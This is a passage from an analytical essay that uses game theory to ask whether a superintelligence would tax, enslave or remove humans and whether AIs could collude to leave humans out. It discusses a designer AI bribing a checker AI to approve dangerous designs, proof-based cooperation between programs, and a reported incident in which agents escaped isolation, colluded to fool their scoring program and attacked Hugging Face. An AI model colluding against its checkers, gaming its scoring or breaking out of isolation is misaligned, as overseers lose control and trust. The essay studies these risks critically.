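T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which we can rearrange as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the present value of what the machine loses next period if it seizes everything today. The right side is what it gains today by doing so. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.67.

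Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to bargain, because a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But, as Nash pointed out, a discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. If the machine thinks there is a 40 per cent chance each year that a rival will replace it, its yearly discount factor is at most 0.6. It would then seize everything immediately, no matter how long it could otherwise last.

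The humans in this case don't bargain, and in Thompson's model they have no choices. They are in Weak's position when Strong forces him to work and leaves him just enough to live on. Thompson grants that the machine might enslave people, and expects it to give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. It would have no such reason to feed Tom, who produces nothing, although others might feed him from what they had left after tax. The nearest thing to a bargain is Thompson's suggestion that the machine might commit to a fixed tax so that people would invest more.

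Humans have more to bargain with in Thompson's last case, where the machine has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many other machines are competing for the same zinc. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to survive, so there is little to steal. If the machine wants more zinc, it has to pay them in advance to mine it.

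Suppose the zinc is worth 50 units to the machine on delivery, and it could gain 40 units now by ignoring the humans and doing something else. The machine pays in advance if 50 units later are worth at least 40 now, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.8 for the time until delivery. In this model, people have something to withhold even though they can't resist. But the model doesn't allow the machine to take its payment back when it collects the zinc, or to force people into the mines, though Strong could do both to Weak.

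### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson concludes that humans lose everything only if the machine is impatient and they can neither punish it nor escape to a rival. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the machine gets less in later periods if it ruins people than if it taxes them. His model leaves out what the machine could do with the land, water and energy that people use to stay alive.

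We can add this to the model, though the calculation is not Thompson's. Suppose that removing humans frees resources worth R to the machine in every later period, after it has paid for robots to do any human work it still needs. Then R takes the place of s, and the machine prefers taxation only if

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T.

If R is 30, δ must be at least 60/70, or about 0.86. If R is 50, δ would have to be at least 60/50 = 1.2, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. Whenever R is greater than T, taxation is never the better policy, however patient the machine is. The table gives the total value of each policy to the machine.

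| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax people 40 every period | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Seize everything, then take 10 every period | 110 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Remove people, then gain 50 every period | 150 | 550 | 5,050 |

In Thompson's version, a more patient machine has less reason to remove people, because it gives more weight to the taxes it would lose. If R is 50, however, patience makes removal more attractive, because the machine gains 10 units more than the tax in every later period. Removal is then worth 1,050 units more than taxation at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 70 units more at 0.5.

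This kind of protection lasts only while T, the value of people's surplus output, is greater than R, the value of the best alternative use of what they live on. R is probably small while machines still need people to run mines and power stations, and larger once robots can do this work. People could also become more productive, which would raise T, but they would still need food, warmth and space even if there were little useful work for them. If R ever overtakes T, a machine that has taxed people for a century has a selfish reason to stop protecting them.

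Thompson briefly considers a machine that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting the air. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop, and correctly points out that the greater the harm, the more reason they have to find a way to pay. But they may still have nothing the machine wants.

Humans without bargaining power would need a superintelligence to respect them for some other reason. Steven Livingston and Mathias Risse, who write about AI and human rights, have considered what intelligent machines might owe humans. One possibility is that a machine would recognise the remarkable abilities of the human brain and respond with respect. But humans have seldom responded that way to the remarkable abilities of animals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could also understand what is impressive about people and still value them less than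 the metal it needs.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson thinks people will keep producing something worth taxing because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain it with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but she hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

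The same can happen when one party is far better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can grow 100 units of food or make 20 repairs, while a person can grow 1 unit or make 4 repairs.

| | Food grown in an hour | Repairs made in an hour | Food given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

In the time each would take to make one repair, the AI could grow 5 units of food and the person only a quarter of a unit. Both gain if the AI gives the person more than a quarter of a unit but less than 5 for each repair. At 1 unit per repair, the person gets 4 units for an hour's work instead of growing 1. The AI gives up 4 units for the 4 repairs, instead of the 20 it could have grown in the time it would take to make them itself.

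The person may still not earn enough to live on. Suppose the AI improves and can make 200 repairs an hour, so that it gives up only half a unit of food for each one. It will now trade at most 2 units for the person's 4 repairs. That is still more than the 1 unit he could grow, so he gains from the trade. But if he needs 3 units for every hour he works, he will starve whether he trades or not.

The AI may also have a better use for the resources that keep a human worker alive. Alice hires Betty because Alice has only so many hours in a day, but as Salib and Goldstein admit, an AI can copy itself and do many jobs at once. Each copy needs computing power and energy. If a copy makes 200 repairs an hour and a person makes 4, an hour of the person's work saves the copy a fiftieth of an hour. If supporting the person for that hour takes more than a fiftieth of the energy a copy uses in an hour,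 the AI gets more repairs by giving that energy to another copy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, give a similar reply to people who hope for trade. They argue that it could serve its goals better by using the matter and energy that sustain humans for something else. The argument from comparative advantage doesn't answer this, because it compares trading only with leaving each other alone. In the example, the person's repairs are worth 2 units of food an hour to the AI, and he won't work for less than the 1 unit he could grow, so the AI gains at most 1 unit an hour by hiring him. If it could grow 10 units an hour on his plot, it would gain more by taking the plot. The AI has reason to bargain only if it gains more that way than by force, just as Strong has reason to farm with Weak only if farming brings in more than raiding him.

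Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace replies that ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning or mending things in places too small for our hands, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on terms. A superintelligence could talk to us, so the comparison doesn't show that it would have no use for us.

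Grace is right about this, and her point also applies to the mosquitoes discussed earlier, which can hurt people but can't agree to stop. Being able to talk would not save every ant colony, though. To survive where someone wanted to build a house, a colony would have to offer work worth more than the site, or be able to move somewhere nobody wanted.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein start from an earlier stage, when AIs are roughly as capable as humans and a war between AIs and humans would be risky for both. Humans have a good deal of power at this stage because they own the computers that AIs run on, and the law treats an AI as the property of the company that built it. If an AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has a strong reason to reprogram it or shut it down. The AI can expect this, so it has reason to disable the humans first, and they have reason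 to act before it does.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma with illustrative numbers. An attack means trying to disempower the other side permanently, because a weakened enemy might recover and strike back. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

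Threatening to punish the AI for attacking makes no difference, since it already expects humans to shut it down if they can.

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted, while still letting companies make them work. In one version of the model, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to war, which would bring it 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3,000. But this works only if there is more than 4,000 to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and the humans need more than 3,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both.

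The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because every improvement in its treatment requires humans to give something up. If humans expected it to become stronger than they are, they would have reason to attack it while they still could.

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a war. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing power in exchange for work on a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each side, which is more than either could gain from a successful attack.

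This improves on the right not to be deleted, because both sides gain from each trade and so have reason to keep the system going. Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could easily have replaced the other with machines.

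The figure of 1,667 trades also makes peace look easier than it is, because it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but below a certain level of patience, no number is enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 units each is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000. For it to be worth 5,000, δ must be at least 0.9994. That requirement is mild if trades are frequent, since at a thousand trades a year it is equivalent to a yearly discount factor of about 0.55.

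A larger problem is that peace has to remain the better option for the AI over time. In the model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In reality, an AI could make 1,667 profitable trades, keep the proceeds and then attack. It would hold back only if it expected future trades to be worth more than an attack. If human work became less useful and each trade brought the AI only 0.3 units, it would need to expect about 16,667 more trades. It would need to expect even more if attacking also became safer and more profitable as the AI grew stronger.

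Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans run out of things to offer. An AI might buy human land and minerals peacefully for a while, but once it had bought them, trade would continue only if human labour were still valuable. They also suggest that humans could threaten to destroy valuable resources if an AI took over, which would be like threatening to burn Strong's crop. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which may need nothing from us. So contract rights could keep the peace while humans and AIs are useful and dangerous to each other, but for the peace to last, humans would have to remain useful indefinitely.

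Trade doesn't remove the danger of war even during that period. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting to trade. Contract rights turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game, so peace depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein think established law can help here, because it helps each side predict what the other will do.

### Living under the same law

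Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, also argues for bringing AIs into the legal system. He thinks AIs that could own property and choose their work would have a peaceful way to pursue their goals, and so less reason to rebel.

Sharing a legal system with AIs might keep protecting people after their work had lost its value. Retired people own a lot and produce little, and younger people could easily take their property. One reason they don't is that the courts that protect a pensioner's savings also protect everyone else's. If AIs held their own property and settled their own disputes under the same laws as humans, they might leave human property alone for the same reason, and people could live on their investments.

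Suppose each AI owns 100 units and would gain 10 more if the AIs seized and divided everything humans own. If the seizure has a 20 per cent chance of causing the legal system to collapse and the AIs to lose their original holdings, each AI expects to lose 20 units to gain 10. The AIs then do better to respect human property, even if humans have nothing left to sell. If the risk is only 2 per cent, each expects to lose 2 units, so they do better to seize the property.

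Under this arrangement, humans need bargaining power only until AIs depend on the law to deal with one another. After that, people are safe as long as AIs can't remove human rights without endangering their own. That danger might be high if human and AI property were thoroughly mixed, for example if both owned shares in the same companies. It would be much lower if the AIs could first agree among themselves on a rule that left humans out, as the ten villagers could with the two who never contribute.

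## Could AIs make an agreement among themselves that leaves humans out?

AIs that wanted to seize human property without endangering their own would have to agree on a rule and trust one another to keep it. Any of them might gain by cheating, as Strong and Weak each could in their common field. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that superintelligences could solve this problem by reading one another's code. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't join the agreement. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, the obvious equilibrium would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

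AIs could agree to leave humans out without liking one another or sharing the same goals. In Yudkowsky's example, people use one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. People hope to play them off against each other, but the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The designer could also hide in its design the code for a new superintelligence built to divide the universe between them. The checker would recognise the code's purpose, but a human wouldn't.

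### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied how this kind of trust could work, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. The game is played only once, so neither player can punish the other later for cheating. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that either player would do worse by switching to a different program.

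Suppose again that a player gets 1 for exploiting the opponent, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2/3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

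A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it will do, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Assuming that arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

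It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each cooperates only if the other does. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, the first will find it and cooperate, so A is true. So if there is a proof of "A and B", both are true.

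That last sentence only says what would happen if a proof existed, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that one does. According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is "A and B". The system can prove the conditional statement from how the two programs work, so it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same result for FairBot against itself and treats the pair as a program equilibrium. If one player switched to a program that defects, FairBot would find no proof and would defect too, so that player would get 1/3 instead of 2/3.

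The two programs don't have to share a programming language or even axioms. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several other designs that cooperate with themselves, including one that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate if it does. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because different companies' AIs are unlikely to be exact copies of each other.

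FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot must also assume that arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise it can't rule out a false proof that the defecting program cooperates.

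| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| PrudentBot | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |

PrudentBot, like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker but almost certainly won't, so one can describe it as cooperating with her. Yet nobody thinks she should repay it by infecting her friends. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would be different if the virus could predict her behavior and mutate accordingly, since she might then negotiate with it.

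A person who deals with PrudentBot but can't read its code is in much the same position as the virus. Her choice can't depend on what the code contains. If she cooperates, PrudentBot defects and she gets nothing. If she refuses, they both get 1/3, whereas two PrudentBots would get 2/3 each. She could base her decision on the AI's promises instead, but an AI that would cheat her could make the same promises.

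She could also submit a FairBot and let it read the code for her. FairBot's rule is short enough for a person to understand, so she isn't excluded merely because she can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning. But a program that could prove anything useful about a superintelligence might have to be a superintelligence too, and she would need some reason to trust it.

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." Their results assume that programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and finding the proofs might take impossibly long. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one obvious deal. The staple AI can learn from its partner's code that the partner will keep an agreement, but this doesn't help the two choose an agreement if each has committed itself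 to accepting no less than 60 per cent of the universe.

### Weakness and bad luck

Two small games show different reasons why an agreement between AIs could leave a human out. The players in each game are two AIs, A and B, and one human.

In the first game, the two AIs can make 10 units together, with or without the human. The human and one AI can't make anything, and neither can anyone alone. If the human gets 1 unit, the AIs have 9 between them, but they can get 10 by leaving her out. The same reasoning applies to any share above zero, so she gets nothing. Like the two villagers who could never provide a harvest, she adds nothing to what the others can make.

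The human may get nothing even if she is useful. Suppose that she and either AI could make 4 units together. If A gets only 3 units from its deal with B, it can leave and work with her instead, keeping 3.5 units and giving her 0.5. The same is true of B, so each AI must get at least 4 units from their deal. Her usefulness therefore protects each AI from a bad deal with the other, but the AIs can still take 5 units each and leave her with nothing.

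In the second game, all three are equally strong, and any two can take all 10 units from the third. No division is stable. A pair can gain from a new deal unless they already hold all 10 units between them. If all three pairs held 10, their totals would add up to 30, but that sum counts each player's share twice, so it can only be 20. If everyone starts with an equal share, for example, A and B can shut out the human and take 5 each. The human can then offer B 6 units and keep 4, and A can outbid her in turn. Barasz and colleagues describe a similar game, in which three programs lose a prize unless a majority agrees on how to split it, and leave it as an open problem.

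All three players in the second game have equal bargaining power, so it can't explain why one of them ends up with nothing, but trust might. Suppose the AIs can verify a deal with each other, but a deal with the human holds only 70 per cent of the time, and she and her partner get nothing if it fails. Her deals are then worth 7 of the 10 units on average, so she can still tempt away any AI that is getting less than 7, and the AIs can't both get that much. If her deals hold only 40 per cent of the time, they are worth 4 units, and the AIs can safely take 5 each.

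| | Value of a deal between the AIs | Value of a deal between one AI and the human | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adds nothing | 10 | 0 | Human gets 0 |
| Human is useful to one AI alone | 10 | 4 | Human gets 0 |
| Any two can take everything | 10 | 10 | None |
| Same, but human deals hold 70% of the time | 10 | 7 | None |
| Same, but human deals hold 40% of the time | 10 | 4 | Human gets 0 |

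So enough distrust can turn the second game into the first. The human is just as strong, but the AIs can exclude her once a deal with her is worth at most half as much as a deal between them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires AIs to trust one another much more than they trust us, but it doesn't require humans to be powerless.

The second game also creates a difficulty for his twenty superintelligences. If any eleven could overpower the other nine, they might turn on the nine as readily as on humanity. Each AI could fear being one of the nine and so want a rule that protects every member of the group. That rule might protect humans too, but the AIs could instead agree to spare only those who can read their code and have verifiably made the same promise, which would cover all twenty of them and no humans.

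### Would AIs trust one another more than us?

AIs with different owners may be unable to inspect one another, because companies usually keep their best systems secret and have strong reasons to stop rivals from examining them. Companies also have strong reasons to inspect their own AIs. Anything that helps AIs trust one another may also help their owners catch them colluding. For example, if AIs recruit one another by email, an employee can pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

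Present AI systems are also enormous networks of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about what they will do. Yudkowsky himself insists that people can't tell what happens inside them. He expects superintelligences to do better, but says they may have to estimate what another's code is. They would then be more like Gauthier's translucent people than like FairBot, and cooperation would depend on how often they misjudged one another. This seems a good reason to doubt that AIs will form such a coalition soon, but a weaker reason to doubt it of AIs that can understand other AIs far better than their owners can.

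An AI may also have more in common with particular humans than with other AIs. The staple AI and the paperclip AI share no goals, whereas an AI that a company has trained to serve its customers may care at least a little about them. In the second game, suppose A values each unit the human gets at half a unit of its own. An equal split with her is then worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 to A, so B would have to offer A more than 7.5 units to compete. In the first game, A's concern for the human gets her nothing, because A would still rather have each unit for itself.

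If every AI faithfully served its owner, an agreement among AIs would in effect be an agreement among their owners. It could still leave out people who own no AI, unless some owner cared about them.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can make collusion among AIs difficult by how they use them. They can use many systems with different designs and training, give each a limited task, limit communication between them, and have some check the others' work. A conspiracy would then fail if even one system exposed it. Suppose ten AIs check a design, and each has an 80 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy. The chance that all ten join is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike.

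Yudkowsky thinks such schemes will stop working once AIs can reason well enough about one another's code, because any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". The ten checkers would then no longer decide independently, even if their designs differed. Drexler's proposal looks more promising for systems below that level, but it requires developers to give up some convenient arrangements, such as running thousands of copies of one model that can pass work to each other.

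### Preferences and teamwork among existing AIs

Language models already show some tendency to favour one another's work. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films. Both options were in fact the same item, described once by a human and once by a language model. The study used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen human research assistants also made choices, without being told who had written each description.

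| Item described | Models chose GPT-4's text | Humans chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Laurito and colleagues use the human figures as a rough check on quality. If the models had chosen GPT-4's descriptions only because they were better, people should have preferred them about as often. The gap between models and people is large for products and much smaller for films, and it disappears for film descriptions written by the older GPT-3.5. The human sample was small, and the models studied are now several generations old.

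The preference for AI-written text could harm people even if no AI intends it. If companies let AIs choose their suppliers, sellers who write their own descriptions may lose business to sellers who pay for an AI to do it. But this is not a coalition, because nobody told the models which text came from an AI, and they gave up nothing and got nothing in return. A person can also benefit from the preference by having an AI write for her.

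METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes a far more elaborate case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The July 2026 incident began when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

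The agents divided up the work, gave one another orders and developed rules for vetoing risky steps. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They warn that the AI may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

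This is strong evidence that AIs can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Copies can trust each other more easily than strangers can. Barasz and colleagues discuss an old argument that a player facing someone just like himself should cooperate, because the other player will make the same decision he does.

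The agents had simpler ways to establish trust than reading code. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature identifies who sent a message but doesn't guarantee that the sender will keep its word.

Some agents also helped others when they could expect nothing in return. They ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, or that would send the others useful information only after the agents running them had shut down. A selfish agent in its last round would have no reason to do this. METR did find a few trades, including one in which two agents each offered to keep a process running for the other, but both were working on the same scheme.

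The staple AI and the paperclip AI would have to divide a universe that each wants for itself. The agents on the message board had much less to divide, because a general method of fooling the scoring program would have worked for all of them. An agent that discovered such a method could share it without losing anything.
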